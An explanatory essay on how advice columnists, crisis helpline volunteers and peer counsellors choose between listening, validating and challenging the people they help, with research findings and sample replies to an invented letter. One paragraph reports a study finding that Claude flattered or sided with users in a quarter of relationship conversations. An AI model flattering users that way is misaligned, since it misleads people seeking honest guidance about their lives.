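# What advice columnists and helpline counsellors learned about challenging the people they help

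## Helping strangers who tell one side of a story

Advice columns, helplines and peer support groups offer people help with personal troubles from someone outside their own lives. The people who respond, whether paid or volunteer, have long disagreed about when to tell someone that they are wrong and when only to listen. The decision is difficult partly because they usually know little about the person they are helping.

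### Three kinds of helper

An advice columnist picks a reader's letter and answers it in public, usually in a few paragraphs. Advice columns date back to 1690s London, and nobody needs a licence to write one. Emily Yoffe, the third writer of the online magazine Slate's column Dear Prudence, said in Hazlitt's *My Boss Has Body Odour and I Have Sex with My Twin* that she had "no particular qualifications" for the job. Jenée Desmond-Harris, who took over the column in 2021, told the journalism institute Poynter (2021) that she too sometimes wonders why she should advise anyone, and that she goes back to her predecessor Daniel M. Lavery's remark that someone asked for the advice. Alison Green, who writes the workplace column Ask a Manager, receives 60 to 75 questions a day. Columnists also write for thousands of readers who didn't ask for advice. A columnist at the Santa Barbara Independent wondered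 how to both satisfy the person with the problem and entertain the readers, and which mattered more. A harsh answer may well please the readers more than it helps the person who wrote in.

Helpline workers take calls, texts and online chats from people who usually give no name. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review by Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues (2026) of such services for people with suicidal thoughts, says that to be easy to use, a service should be simple to reach, confidential, free if possible, and without a waiting list. Volunteers do most of this work. The crisis lines Samaritans, in Britain and Ireland, and Lifeline, in Australia, generally require no professional qualification, as *Experiences and wellbeing of Samaritans crisis line volunteers in Ireland* notes, but they do train people. Lifeline's workers take a nationally accredited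 course in crisis support, according to *I Called When I Was at My Lowest*, a study of Australian men who had used helplines. Some of those men doubted the workers' skill, but the research gives their doubt little support. The Australian study cites evidence that volunteers show more empathy than paid professionals and often get better results, while a Canadian study of 1,206 callers, included in Spahn and colleagues' review, found no significant difference between volunteers and paid staff.

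A peer counsellor has been through the same trouble as the person they are helping, such as problem drinking, debt, bereavement or a stay in a psychiatric ward. That experience gives them authority, and sharing it is part of how they help. Helpline volunteers, by contrast, commonly keep quiet about their own lives so that attention stays on the caller. *Impact of Crisis Line Volunteering on Mental Wellbeing and the Associated Factors*, a systematic review, calls this principle non-disclosure.

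Some services use the word "peer" more loosely. At Teen Line, a Los Angeles charity, about 150 volunteers aged 14 to 18 answer other teenagers for four hours each evening. *Evaluating the Experience of Teen-to-Teen Crisis Line Volunteers* reports a total of 21,157 texts, calls and emails for 2019. The volunteers are close in age to the people who contact them, but may not share their trouble. Even when people do share a trouble, talking to each other doesn't always help. Spahn and colleagues describe a moderated Dutch forum where suicidal people wrote to one another. Of the users who answered a survey, 35% felt better afterwards, 53% noticed no change and 12% felt worse. The forum is a weak test of peer counselling because none of its users has the job of counsellor, but the results are evidence against the idea that shared experience is enough.

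### What the helper does not know

All three kinds of helper hear one side of a story from someone who is, or was until recently, a stranger. The absent party, meaning the partner, relative or colleague the person complains about, has no chance to reply. In *Daniel M. Lavery on the Reckless Optimism of Advice Columnists*, Lavery describes answering roughly forty questions a week at Dear Prudence. Each letter gave him a few paragraphs about the problem as the writer understood it and the other people the writer thought relevant. Before he could recommend anything, he had to decide whether he believed the writer was representing their own condition faithfully. He also had to guess what the writer already thought they should do, and look for a workable compromise between that and his own view.

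Helpers differ in how far they can make up for hearing only one side. A helpline counsellor can ask another question and hear the pause before the answer, while a columnist has only the text. A peer who meets the same person every week may hear the story several times and notice when it changes.

Few columnists or counsellors find out what happened next. Lavery never knew whether a writer had taken his advice or done the opposite. Crisis line volunteers are in the same position, and the systematic review of their wellbeing found that not knowing how a call turned out contributes to burnout, as does having no standard for judging whether it went well. A person can also answer calls or letters for twenty years and become very sure about what works, with hardly any feedback that could have corrected them. Their convictions are worth taking seriously as experience of the conversation itself,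 but they are much weaker evidence about the caller's life a month later.

But some American crisis centres ring suicidal callers back, and some callers return on their own. One volunteer quoted in *How Demanding Is Volunteer Work at a Crisis Line?* recognised a man calling himself John, who came to the chat service several times a week with the same story. He had lost his job and his partner six months earlier. Another sympathetic hearing may affect a caller like John differently from the first.

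Finally, the person can leave. In another case from the same study, a caller who seemed to have been drinking shouted that the people on the line were idiots and hung up. A letter-writer can ignore the reply or try another columnist. Lavery sees this freedom as a reason for columnists to speak plainly, because they have no relationship to protect and no need to save face, and the writer loses nothing by ignoring a bad answer. On a crisis line, the same freedom is a reason for caution, because a caller who takes offence and hangs up may have nobody else to talk to that night.

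### Validation, challenge and confrontation

Arguments about these matters go wrong easily, because people use "support" and "honesty" for several things at once. Three narrower terms help.

Validation means telling a person that their feelings make sense. A helper can do this without agreeing with the person's account of what happened or with what they plan to do about it. Challenge means any response that questions a person's account, belief or plan, from a gentle query to a flat contradiction. Confrontation is a form of challenge in which the helper directly criticises what a person does or believes without being asked. A columnist who answers "Am I being unfair to my wife?" with "Yes" has challenged the writer but not confronted him, because he asked.

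A helper can validate someone's feelings and challenge their plan or their account of events in the same reply. Suppose a man's manager has presented his work as her own, and he wants to email the whole company about it tonight. A helper might say, "Anyone would be furious. What do you think happens on Monday if you send that?" This accepts his anger and questions his plan. Or suppose a woman has seen a photograph of her friends at a dinner and is certain that they left her out on purpose. A helper might say, "That's a lonely way to find out. Do you know who did the inviting?" This accepts her feelings and questions her account of what happened. It would be a mistake to tell the man, "Send it if you like, but I can't see why you're so upset," because that accepts his plan and dismisses his anger.

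Working columnists deliberately challenge the people who write to them. Sophia Benoit's first published answer in her advice newsletter went to a single man who felt bad about not wanting to commit to one person. Poynter calls her reply "validating yet politely challenging". Benoit questioned some of his assumptions and acknowledged that he had got further in his thinking than others before him.

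Only some questions are challenges. A woman wrote to a crisis chat about her mother, who had Alzheimer's disease and lived alone. She wanted her mother to move into a nursing home, but the doctor thought it unnecessary, and she felt that nobody would listen. The volunteer listened and asked questions, and the woman calmed down and worked out for herself whom she could approach for practical support. Such questions help a person think without challenging their plan. "What does your mother want?" would have been a challenge, however kindly the volunteer asked it, because it brings in the view of someone who is absent from the conversation.

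### A letter about a brother

An invented letter shows how much can depend on what the helper has not heard.

> My brother has not spoken to me for four months. He had got himself into debt and was hiding it from everyone, so I told our parents. Somebody had to. Since then he has ignored my calls and missed my birthday. I did it because I care about him, and he is behaving as if I were the one who had done something wrong. How do I get him to apologise?

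The writer may be telling the exact truth in every sentence. She still leaves out most of what a careful judge would want to know:

- how she learned about the debts, and whether her brother told her in confidence
- whether she talked to him before she went to their parents, or warned him that she would
- how much he owes and to whom, since an overdrawn credit card and a lender who makes threats call for different kinds of worry
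- whether their parents' money was at risk
- what the parents did when they heard
- how brother and sister got on before any of this, and whether she has passed on his secrets before
- whether anyone else has heard from him in those four months, and whether he is safe
- what exactly he should apologise for, and whether she would take him back without an apology.

The letter's six sentences fit two quite different histories. In one, the brother confided in her after she promised to keep quiet, and he had already arranged a repayment plan when she told their parents over a family lunch. In that case, she is asking for an apology from the person she hurt. In the other, he was about to persuade their parents to guarantee a loan, and she begged him for weeks to tell them himself before speaking up the day before they signed.

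Real columnists get letters much like this one. A 70-year-old reader of the column Dear Annie, which ArcaMax carries, asked whether letters about family estrangement ever give the full story. In the reader's experience, a relative who cuts off contact is more often responding to years of hurt or unresolved conflict that the letter-writer may not acknowledge, though sometimes the break really is unfair. The columnist agreed that there are always two sides. That is a good reason not to treat the sister's account as settled, but it doesn't show whether her case involves unacknowledged hurt or an unfair break. A helper who assumes that she must be hiding something has also gone beyond the evidence.

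The following replies show how the terms above apply. "Four months of silence from a brother must hurt" validates her without taking a position on who was right. "He owes you an apology" goes further, since it accepts her whole account and blames a man who has not given his side. "Did he know you were going to tell them?" mildly challenges her account. "Would an apology you had to force out of him be worth having?" challenges her plan but not her account. "You betrayed him and now you want him to say sorry for it" is confrontation, because she asked how to get an apology and received a judgment of her conduct based on facts the helper does not have.

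The question of how to answer her now arises for AI systems too, because people bring them the same kind of problem. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports a survey in which 27% of American adults who use the internet had turned to AI for emotional or social purposes, and 53% of that group had sought its advice on difficult situations with other people. People ask for life advice in about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, and nearly half of those conversations are about relationships and other dealings between people, according to an internal OpenAI document described by The New York Times and summarised in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026). An AI system also hears only the sister's side. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy in a quarter of Claude's conversations about relationships,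 meaning that Claude sided with or flattered the user when the facts or the user's interest called for something else.

### Five positions

Helpers have taken five main positions on when to challenge. Many helplines hold that the worker should be non-directive, which means listening, reflecting back what the caller feels and leaving the decision to the caller. Many advice columnists hold that a person who asks for a judgment should get an honest one. In Columbia Journalism Review's *The advice column renaissance*, the ¡Hola Papi! columnist claims to be "at liberty to tell certain people to go to hell". Some peer recovery groups have held that people who once made the same excuses should attack those excuses bluntly, whether or not anyone asked. Counsellors who practise motivational interviewing try to draw the reasons for change out of the person instead of supplying them. Those who work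 with emergencies hold that when a life is in danger the helper may override the caller's wishes, up to sending an ambulance or the police without the caller's consent.

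## The case for listening and leaving the decision to the caller

The American psychologist Carl Rogers developed the theory behind the non-directive position. In 1928 he joined a child guidance clinic in Rochester, New York, where the staff decided what was wrong in a family and tried to persuade the parents. In *On Becoming a Person* (1961) he described a case that changed his mind about this approach. A boy was behaving wildly, and Rogers believed the cause was his mother's early rejection of him. He tried over many interviews to get her to see this, failed, and suggested that they stop. She agreed, but on her way out she asked whether he ever took adults for counselling. When he said yes, she sat down again and told him of her despair about her marriage, which was nothing like the tidy history she had given before. Rogers concluded that the client knows what hurts and which problems matter,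 and that he would do better to let the client direct the conversation.

Rogers's *Counseling and Psychotherapy* (1942) argues against giving even good advice, because independent people will reject it to remain their own masters, while dependent people will accept it and become more dependent. Rogers also thought that judgment makes people defend themselves, whereas someone who feels understood has nothing to defend and can look at the parts of the story that reflect badly on them. This is the best argument for the position, because it explains how listening can help people correct themselves. If a counsellor tells the sister in the invented letter that she betrayed her brother, she will explain why she had to, but if the counsellor hears her out, she may mention that he had asked her to keep quiet.

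The argument depends on Rogers's belief that people tend to grow in a healthy direction when someone accepts them. It also depends on the listener having enough time with them. Rogers saw his clients repeatedly, and the mother in Rochester needed many interviews before she said what was really troubling her. The average call to Samaritans, however, lasts about 16 minutes (Turkington, Potts and colleagues, 2024, *Talk Time Differences Between Interregional and Intraregional Calls to a Crisis Helpline*).

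### How helplines turned the principle into rules

Chad Varah, a London vicar, founded Samaritans in 1953 and meant to counsel suicidal people himself. Volunteers kept his visitors company while they waited, and he noticed that many felt better after a volunteer had listened to them and no longer needed to see him. Within months he had handed the work over to the volunteers.

Samaritans' *Contact a Samaritan*, the charity's page for callers, now promises that volunteers "won't judge or tell you what to do". It tells the caller, "You are the expert on your own life," and adds that the volunteers' own opinions don't matter. Volunteers may give a caller who wants advice the contact details of a specialist organisation, but they may not recommend a course of action. A volunteer writing for the health website The Mighty (2019) adds that they may not talk about their own lives either. The Samaritans'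 *Volunteer training*, from a separate organisation in Hong Kong, also asks volunteers to set aside their religious and political convictions.

Volunteers who leave the decision to the caller still have plenty to talk about. In Samaritans' *Helpline volunteer shares words of wisdom*, an American volunteer lists the caller's feelings, past and ways of coping as topics. A Dublin volunteer with 23 years' experience says in The Journal's *Samaritans volunteers are a community of ordinary people who care deeply* that volunteers are "not completely passive" and encourage callers to explore their options.

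Samaritans withholds advice for two reasons. Its *Our mission vision and values* says that people have a right to find their own solution and that telling them what to do "takes responsibility away from them". This reason would hold even if the volunteer knew exactly what the caller should do. The Dublin volunteer's reason is that volunteers don't know enough about the caller's life: "We don't walk in their shoes". The rules cover ordinary troubles as well as emergencies, since only about one in five people who contact Samaritans feel suicidal.

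Student nightlines apply much the same rules at British universities, where students answer calls from other students overnight during term. The first opened at the University of Essex in 1970. Nightlines call themselves non-directive and non-advisory, but they give information. A volunteer can look up the deadline for withdrawing from an exam but should not say whether the caller ought to withdraw.

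An American warm line is a telephone service for people with mental health problems who want company or support but are not in an emergency. The people who answer have had such problems themselves. Christopher Pudlinski has studied these lines since the 1990s. *Asymmetry in interaction on a men's relationship counselling helpline* (Feo, 2012) recounts his finding that warm lines ask workers to leave decisions to the caller, help the caller solve problems, and build a friendly connection between equals. These aims conflict, because a worker who supplies a solution takes over part of the decision and starts to sound like an expert. Warm lines also let workers describe their own troubles, which Samaritans forbids.

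### A call from beginning to end

Suppose a student rings a nightline at one in the morning. She has stopped going to lectures, plans to leave university tomorrow, and has not told her parents.

The volunteer names the service, greets the caller and lets her choose where to begin. This can be awkward. On the Australian men's line that Feo studied, counsellors gave their name and then usually waited, and one caller wondered aloud, "where do I start". But given the choice, a caller may bring up something the volunteer would never have thought to ask about.

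A student tells a helpline volunteer that she can't face another week and that everyone else seems to manage. The volunteer reflects this back: "You're worn out, and it feels as if you're the only one." The reflection validates her feelings and gives her something to correct. If she answers, "I'm not tired, I'm ashamed," they both understand her feelings better.

The volunteer then asks an open question, one that the caller can't answer with yes or no and that contains no suggestion. "What would it be like to leave?" is open, whereas "Have you thought of talking to your tutor?" contains the volunteer's idea. Samaritans makes a deliberate exception for suicide and expects volunteers to ask callers directly whether they are having suicidal thoughts.

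When the student mentions that her parents don't know, the volunteer says nothing for a moment, though many people would rush to reassure her. If the volunteer waits, the student may go on to say what she is afraid her parents will do. A long silence on the telephone can sound like a dead line, so the volunteer murmurs now and then to show that someone is there.

A caller may ask, "What would you do?" A Samaritans volunteer in The Mighty says that some callers expect solutions, and the volunteer then has to explain gently that Samaritans cannot offer advice. A nightline volunteer might add, "It sounds as if you'd like someone to take this decision off you." The caller can then talk about how heavy the decision feels, though she still has to make it.

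At the end, the volunteer doesn't ask her to promise anything. They might talk about how tomorrow looks to her now, and the volunteer might offer the number of the university's advice service. She may still leave in the morning. Kids Helpline, an Australian service for people up to age 25, ends its calls with more structure. In *Don't just listen*, an article about the service's methods, Hawke says that counsellors sum up the caller's goals and planned actions, and invite the caller to ring the same counsellor again after trying them.

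A listening volunteer might answer the letter about the brother like this:

> Thank you for writing. Four months is a long time to hear nothing from your brother, and it sounds as though your birthday was a hard day. You told your parents because you care about him, and now you feel that he is treating you as the one who did wrong. I can't tell you how to get him to apologise, because you know him and I don't. I would like to hear more, if you want to write again. How were things between the two of you before this? What happened around the time you told your parents? If he rang tomorrow, what would you most want to say to him, or to hear?

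The reply contains no judgement about who was right. The question about her parents lets her mention a broken promise, or a loan they were about to guarantee, without being accused of hiding either. The last question lets her discover that she wants her brother back more than she wants an apology. But the reply contains no question about whether anyone has heard from him or whether he is safe, because she didn't raise it. She also asked one question and got three back, and she may not write again.

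### What recorded calls show about the rule

A listener can steer people without giving advice. In 1966 the psychologist Charles Truax analysed recordings of one of Rogers's cases and found that Rogers showed more warmth and understanding after some kinds of remark than after others. Several of the kinds he favoured became more common in what the client said.

Conversation analysts have looked for steering in helpline calls. They record real calls, transcribe them down to the pauses and breaths, and study what each remark does and how the other person responds. Hepburn, Wilkinson and Butler explain in *Intervening with Conversation Analysis in Telephone Helpline Services* that advice is delicate in these calls because it implies that one course of action is better than the others and that the adviser knows more than the caller.

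Feo describes three indirect ways in which Pudlinski found warm line workers giving advice. They put a solution inside a question, told the caller how they had dealt with a similar problem, or mentioned a possible solution as information. In each case the caller could treat the remark as ordinary conversation and ignore the suggestion. In *Accepting and rejecting advice as competent peers*, Pudlinski (2002) examined how callers to three lines in the northeastern United States responded. Those who plainly rejected advice did so by reporting what they were already doing or had already done, which showed that they could think of such options themselves. Most callers gave only a brief acknowledgement, which could mean yes, no or just that they had heard.

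Kids Helpline bars its counsellors from giving explicit advice. *Advice-implicative interrogatives* (Butler, Potter and colleagues, 2010) showed that they put advice into questions instead. In one call quoted by Feo, the counsellor asked whether there was any way the caller could "maybe replace it with an eyeliner" that she could afford. Hepburn and colleagues compare two other examples. "Could you talk to Gary about your concerns?" proposes an action, while "Have you ever talked to anyone about that stuff?" asks about the past and only hints that the caller should have. A young person can answer no to either question without contradicting an adult, since only the caller knows what is possible in their own life.

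Sometimes the counsellors went further and suggested words for the caller to use. *Script proposals* (Emmison, Butler and Danby, 2011) drew mainly on 50 calls that six counsellors answered in 2008. One caller, a 24-year-old woman, was tired of hearing about her mother's troubles. The counsellor told her, "Don't enter into it," and then spoke as if she were the daughter, saying "I'm not your counsellor" and "I'm not your mother", and that she was sorry to hear it but it was not her business. When the counsellor asked whether she would be able to say that, the caller said yes, because she was quite cruel to her mother these days.

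Emmison and colleagues argue that such scripts fit the service's aim of empowering callers, because counsellors build them from what callers have already said and offer them as models to adapt. That defence is fair for many scripts, but not for "Don't enter into it", which is an instruction. The counsellor had also heard only the daughter's account when she suggested words for rebuffing the mother.

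The studies show that counsellors who are not allowed to give advice often do so anyway, phrasing it as a question so that it is easier to refuse. How much this matters depends on which of Samaritans' reasons one accepts. If the aim is to leave responsibility with the caller, a question largely achieves this because the caller can decline the suggestion. But a question does little if the aim is to keep a stranger's ignorant opinions out of the caller's life, and it may even make matters worse, since people can't weigh advice properly if they don't notice they are getting it.

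Open advice can meet resistance, as Rogers predicted. Hepburn and colleagues report that callers to a British child protection helpline, whose officers are free to advise, resisted advice in about a third of calls. These callers typically had not asked for advice and wanted the helpline itself to act. One mother wanted her disruptive daughter taken into care. When the officer suggested taking leave from work to be with her daughter, the mother answered that she had just started the job and was taking on a mortgage.

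### How counsellors avoid taking sides

It is hardest to avoid judging someone who isn't on the call when a helpline deals with relationship troubles. Feo studied 169 recorded calls to MensLine Australia, taken by six of its paid counsellors between December 2008 and July 2009. The calls lasted 38 minutes on average, and callers mostly complained about a wife, former wife or partner. MensLine is not a pure listening service, because it asks counsellors to help callers find practical solutions, though they are told to avoid direct advice.

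A friend who hears such a complaint usually shares the indignation, but the counsellors routinely stayed silent, made a small sound of acknowledgement, asked a factual question or, in some cases, disagreed. One man said that his wife had gone overseas to spend a weekend with another man. The counsellor said nothing. The caller repeated the story, adding that the hotel was expensive and that she had come home and told him everything. The counsellor asked where she had said she was going, and the caller replied that she had said she was going to see the other man. The counsellor said, "Oh right, so she was quite open about it." The caller answered that this was what hurt most.

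Feo suggests that counsellors hold back from agreeing with complaints because that would make the wife responsible for both the trouble and its solution, leaving the caller with nothing to work on. She could not test this because the counsellors never sided with a complaint, so she had no cases to compare. She did observe that callers kept trying to win agreement. Feo and LeCouteur (2017), in *Dealing with third-party complaints on a men’s relationship-counselling helpline*, report the same pattern, with complaints continuing largely because the counsellors had not agreed with them.

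The counsellor in that exchange withheld more than he needed to. "That must have been a terrible weekend" would have validated the man's feelings without judging his wife. A counsellor who avoids anything that might sound like taking sides can end up offering no sympathy, and the caller may mistake the counsellor's neutrality for doubt.

Feo's other main finding supports the case for listening. MensLine assumed that men would rather be given solutions than talk about their feelings, but most of the callers seemed to have rung to talk. In the University of Adelaide's *Phone helplines*, she describes a "tug-of-war" in which counsellors kept steering towards coping strategies while the men wanted to talk at length about how their troubles were affecting them.

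### Alone with a bad plan

Other callers want more than a listener. For *Put your personality into the call* (2024), Trail, O'Gorman and colleagues interviewed 16 men who had used Australian helplines. Yuan, aged 33, said that "listening is great" but that something more helpful has to come after it. Andrew, 46, had wanted someone who was thinking clearly to tell him what to do, because he was "in no state of mind" to make decisions himself. Some young people who answered Kids Helpline's 2016 survey made the same complaint, and one asked for more solutions and fewer questions. Three in four of the 625 respondents said they had more ideas about what to do, according to Hawke, but the survey measured only how they felt after a session, and satisfied users may have been more likely to answer it.

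Andrew's remark challenges a basic assumption of Rogers's theory. The rule treats callers as experts on their own lives, but people often ring when fear, drink or lack of sleep has made them bad judges of what to do next. A volunteer who hears a reckless plan and reflects back only the feeling behind it gives the caller no help in judging the plan. The caller may also take the volunteer's calm as approval, particularly when Samaritans promises to "support the decisions you make". Samaritans will contact the emergency services if an identifiable third person is at risk of serious physical harm, but most bad plans fall well short of that. The sister could keep demanding an apology until her brother gives up on her for good, and no rule would require a volunteer to say anything about it.

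The defenders reply that a volunteer who has known the caller for fifteen minutes can't tell which plans are bad. Leaving a husband, dropping out of university or cutting off a parent may be a disaster or the best thing the caller ever does, and which it is usually depends on facts the volunteer hasn't heard. The caller also has to live with the result if the advice is wrong, while the volunteer never hears of it.

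This argument is convincing where the judgment depends on other people's conduct or on a long history. It is weaker where the caller's own account shows why the plan would fail. If the sister says that she wants her brother back but will never speak to him until he apologises, a volunteer needs no further facts to see that the two may conflict. Not knowing the rest of the story is a reason to ask her about it rather than keep quiet. Hawke says that Kids Helpline counsellors "empathically challenge" inconsistencies in what callers tell them, and still leave the choice of plan to the caller.

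Li, one of the men Trail and colleagues interviewed, suggested that the worker ask at the start whether the caller wants to be listened to or wants help with a solution. That respects the caller's judgment about what kind of help to have, even when their judgment about everything else is shaky. Samaritans volunteers can't offer help with solutions, and the charity warns on its page that its telephone line may not suit people looking for advice.

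## The case for giving an honest verdict

Advice columnists hold that someone who asks "Was I wrong?" has asked for a judgment, and that a helper who withholds it lets them down. Dan Savage, who writes the sex and relationships column Savage Love, says in NPR's *Dan Savage Looks At What Has Changed In The 30 Years* (2021) that readers now look up factual questions themselves. They still send him questions of "situational ethics", in which one person did this, another did that, and the reader wants to know who is right.

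Savage thinks the only qualification an adviser needs is to have been asked. He told NPR that his readers have usually followed him for years before they write, so they know what sort of judgment to expect. This partly answers the helplines' worry that advice sets the adviser above the caller. *The emergence of the identity of a fictional expert advice-giver* (Locher and Hoffmann, 2006) cites earlier research that people who give unsolicited advice presume an authority that others grant when they ask for advice. Readers can also choose whom to ask, while a Samaritans caller gets whichever volunteer picks up.

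The people around a letter-writer may not tell them the truth. The host of The Kojo Nnamdi Show (2012), introducing the Washington Post columnist Carolyn Hax, observed that relatives are probably biased and that friends tend to say what they think you want to hear. *Newspaper advice columns as a mental health resource* (Dibner, 1974), a study of letters to columns, found that the writers blamed other people for their problems and did not see themselves as needing to change. If such a person's friends all agree with them, a columnist may be the only one to disagree. Some of those writers were presumably right to blame someone else, though, and their letters alone can't show which.

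Dibner also suggested that columns may attract people who would not seek help anywhere else. One man wrote to Slate's Dear Prudence about his wife, who did not want to tell their twins that they came from a donor egg. In a later letter, which the Bangor Daily News (2012) published, he said that Prudence was the first person he had reached out to.

Columnists can enjoy saying no. Hax told The Harvard Crimson (*Ask Her About It*, 2001) how much she liked it when someone "obviously acting selfishly" wrote in for backup and she could reply, "well, no". A verdict can also be a relief to the person asking. Sophia Benoit told Poynter that some of her letters come from people making terrible choices who want permission to carry on or to stop. Others, mostly women, ask whether they are crazy, and she says "they never are". That must be welcome to hear, but a columnist who gives the same answer every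 time is no longer judging each case.

### From the Athenian Mercury to Dear Prudence

John Dunton, a London bookseller, founded the Athenian Mercury in 1691 to answer anonymous readers' questions, which ranged from the cause of the winds to whether dancing was lawful. He credited the answers to a learned Athenian Society. According to Review of Journalism's *Old Questions, New World*, the society was really Dunton and three friends.

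Elizabeth Meriwether Gilmer, who wrote as Dorothy Dix, joined the New Orleans Picayune in 1894 and was the most widely read columnist in the world when she died in 1951. *One Hundred Years of Advice* (Kanervo, Jones and White) compares her columns from the 1940s with Dear Abby's from the early 1990s. Dix wrote with more authority than Abby, and her readers seemed less likely to challenge her. She warned one young man what sort of home he would have "if you let this woman jockey you into marrying her". Abby often gave her opinion and then let readers argue about it in print.

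Pauline Phillips wrote Dear Abby, and her twin sister, Eppie Lederer, wrote its rival, Ann Landers. Both started in the mid-1950s, and at their height the two columns appeared in a combined 1,600 newspapers. Lederer said in TIME's *Interview with ANN LANDERS* that she didn't believe "you have to be a cow to know what milk is", meaning that an adviser did not have to share the reader's troubles.

In a book on advice-givers quoted by Review of Journalism, Jessica Weisberg argues that the twin columnists Phillips and Lederer cared more about what was normal than about what was right. Phillips told readers that it was unwise for a married woman to work full time outside the home. Lederer told wives with abusive husbands to live apart from them but not to divorce. Both women were presumably sincere. The trouble with honesty as a standard is that a columnist can give her honest opinion and still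 only be repeating the prejudices of her time to someone who may act on them.

Savage began his column as a joke in 1991 in The Stranger, a Seattle weekly. The joke was to treat straight readers with the contempt that straight columnists had always shown gay readers, and straight readers loved it. Slate launched Dear Prudence in 1997. Hax's column began the same year, after she told an editor at the Post, where she had worked for several years, that the ailing genre needed "a snotty 30-year-old". Some newer columnists claim much less authority. Kai Cheng Thom, who writes for the Canadian magazine Xtra, told a reader who asked when it was right to cast someone out, "I do not know the answers to your questions."

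### How columnists read a letter

Columnists learn on the job, but their accounts of the work have much in common. They look for what the letter leaves out. Daniel Lavery said in Griffith Review's *Ask me anything* (2024) that as Prudence he took writers at their word unless something in the letter suggested they had missed the point. In a handful of cases, a writer had unwittingly included a detail that undermined their own story, and he told them to reassess the whole situation. At other times he accepted the facts but pointed out that the writer had passed up several chances to talk to the other person before tempers flared.

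Most columnists can't ask for clarification, although Savage emails some of the people who write to him for more information. Alison Green of Ask a Manager handles missing details by telling readers what to do, then adding that if their boss is a different sort of person, it won't work and they should do something else.

Columnists also try to address the problem underlying a reader's question. In 2022 a reader asked Hax about a boyfriend who hated cats. Hax sided with the cat, though she doesn't like cats, and called it a "hairy decoy" that kept the writer from asking whether this man would accept them as they were. Another reader had proposed to her boyfriend and wanted to elope. He wanted a big wedding but left all the planning to her. When she asked for suggestions, Hax asked why she was planning it at all, and whether he would leave the housework and child care to her too. Hax advised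 her to tell him kindly that he could have his big wedding if he took the lead in organising it. That advice is sensible even if he would do his share at home. The warning about housework is more of a guess, because Hax had only the bride's word that he seemed indifferent.

Someone has to speak for the absent party, and Hax tries to do so by treating each letter as a word problem and working out what every person in it would be thinking. Her former husband, Nick Galifianakis, draws the column's cartoons and edits her drafts. He told The Kojo Nnamdi Show that he warns her when she starts to sound like an advice columnist, and Hax said he also tells her when she has ignored somebody's point of view. If she rejects his changes, he makes her explain why. A helpline volunteer, by contrast, has to reply within seconds, with nobody to check the reply first.

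Every reply has to serve people who didn't write in. Locher and Hoffmann analysed 280 exchanges from a health column at an American university, which they call "Lucy Answers". The column receives more than 2,000 questions a week, and the staff answer five. Everyone else has to look for a similar question in the archive. Starshine Roshell, the Santa Barbara Independent columnist, and Cheryl Strayed, who wrote Dear Sugar, agreed that they felt obliged to imagine every way a letter writer's situation might turn out. That makes an answer more useful to other readers, though the letter writer may have to pick out the part that applies to her.

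Some questions need an expert's answer. Dear Abby asked lawyers about liability for dangerous property and the US Centers for Disease Control about how AIDS might spread, and she often referred readers to professionals. Strayed would answer letters about drug addiction or an affair, but not one asking whether a mother should give up her baby for adoption.

Columnists hedge more than their reputation suggests. After 15 years, Hax still woke at night afraid that she had got something completely wrong. She said that she prefers "please think about these things" to telling people what to do, partly so that she won't be responsible for a bad outcome. Amy Dickinson of Ask Amy told Columbia Journalism Review that she wants people to develop an inner voice that tells them what to do, an aim that a Samaritans volunteer could share.

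Lucy Answers also sometimes gives verdicts, although its official policy is to provide non-judgmental information and leave decisions to its readers. When a 17-year-old worried that he was attracted only to tall girls, Lucy first asked him what made this a problem, as a good listener might. She then gave him the verdict he had probably written in for, that nothing was wrong with him.

### A columnist answers the sister

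A columnist might reply to the letter about the brother like this:

> I would first find out whether anyone has heard from your brother, because debts and four months of silence are a worrying mix, and that matters more than who says sorry. If he's all right, I would give up on the apology. Missing your birthday was unkind, but he hid his debts from everybody, I imagine because he was ashamed, and then your parents heard about them from you. You say somebody had to tell them. Perhaps so, if he was about to borrow their savings, but you don't say that he was, or that you talked to him first. If you didn't, you owe him an apology, and yours will have to come before his. If you begged him to tell them and he refused, you can stand by what you did and still be sorry that it humiliated him. Since he won't answer the phone, I would write to tell him you miss him, and leave out the birthday. I would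 advise anyone else who has found out about a relative's debts to speak to the relative first and help them find a debt adviser.

The columnist gives only a conditional verdict on the sister, because the letter doesn't establish which account of the past is true. She also asks about the brother's safety, which the listening volunteer didn't do. But a column is a poor way to raise anything urgent, because of the delay before publication. Ellie Tesher writes her Toronto Star column a week or two ahead, and a monthly magazine takes longer.

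The reply also relies on a guess that the brother was ashamed. The sister never said so, and he may have hidden his debts so that he could go on borrowing. She also didn't ask whether she owed him an apology. A columnist would say that she raised the matter by complaining that he treats her as the one who did wrong. That is reasonable here, but a columnist could find a similar opening in almost any letter and use it to criticise people who had asked for something else.

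### When the columnist is wrong

Tesher once gave a verdict that her newspaper made her take back. A woman wrote that her boyfriend had repeatedly threatened to kill her for being unfaithful and had pointed a gun at her head. She asked whether her cheating warranted his anger. Tesher answered that the cheating was "deplorable and led to this frightening situation".

On the day the column appeared, the Star's public editor, Donovan Vincent, rang Tesher to say that she needed to apologise. She reread her answer and was horrified. She changed the wording and wrote an apology, which the paper made her revise several times. She told Review of Journalism that this was the only time in 20 years she had filed a reply without rereading it. She said she had been picturing her own daughter, and would have screamed at her to save her. The editor who let the column through said he was wary of even suggesting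 that a columnist of her standing reconsider.

The answer to the woman's question was clear without further facts, because nothing she had done could justify a gun to her head. Tesher judged the cheating instead, which seemed to confirm what the woman feared. The case is a strong argument for having an editor willing to object. It is a weaker argument against verdicts, because she needed a plain "no", and a volunteer who kept strictly to the rule against judging might have struggled to say it. Tesher's name was on the column, so readers and the paper knew whom to hold to account.

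Columnists learn of other mistakes only if the letter writer reports back. In May 2023 a young woman wrote to Love Letters, Meredith Goldstein's column on Boston.com, in a panic because her boyfriend had fallen behind in his studies. Goldstein told her to leave him. Some readers told her to back off and let him be young. She stayed, and later wrote that having someone who slowed her down had become a blessing. She had taken most from a reader's remark that a PhD and a bank robber could make a relationship work. Goldstein replied that she apparently hadn't given her the right advice.

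Few professionals admit an error so readily in front of their customers. But Goldstein went on to say that bad advice can help if the adviser is kind, because it makes people notice that they want something else. If both good and bad advice help, no outcome could count against a columnist. The update is also weaker evidence than it looks, because although the woman is happy with the man she stayed with, nobody knows how she would have felt if she had left.

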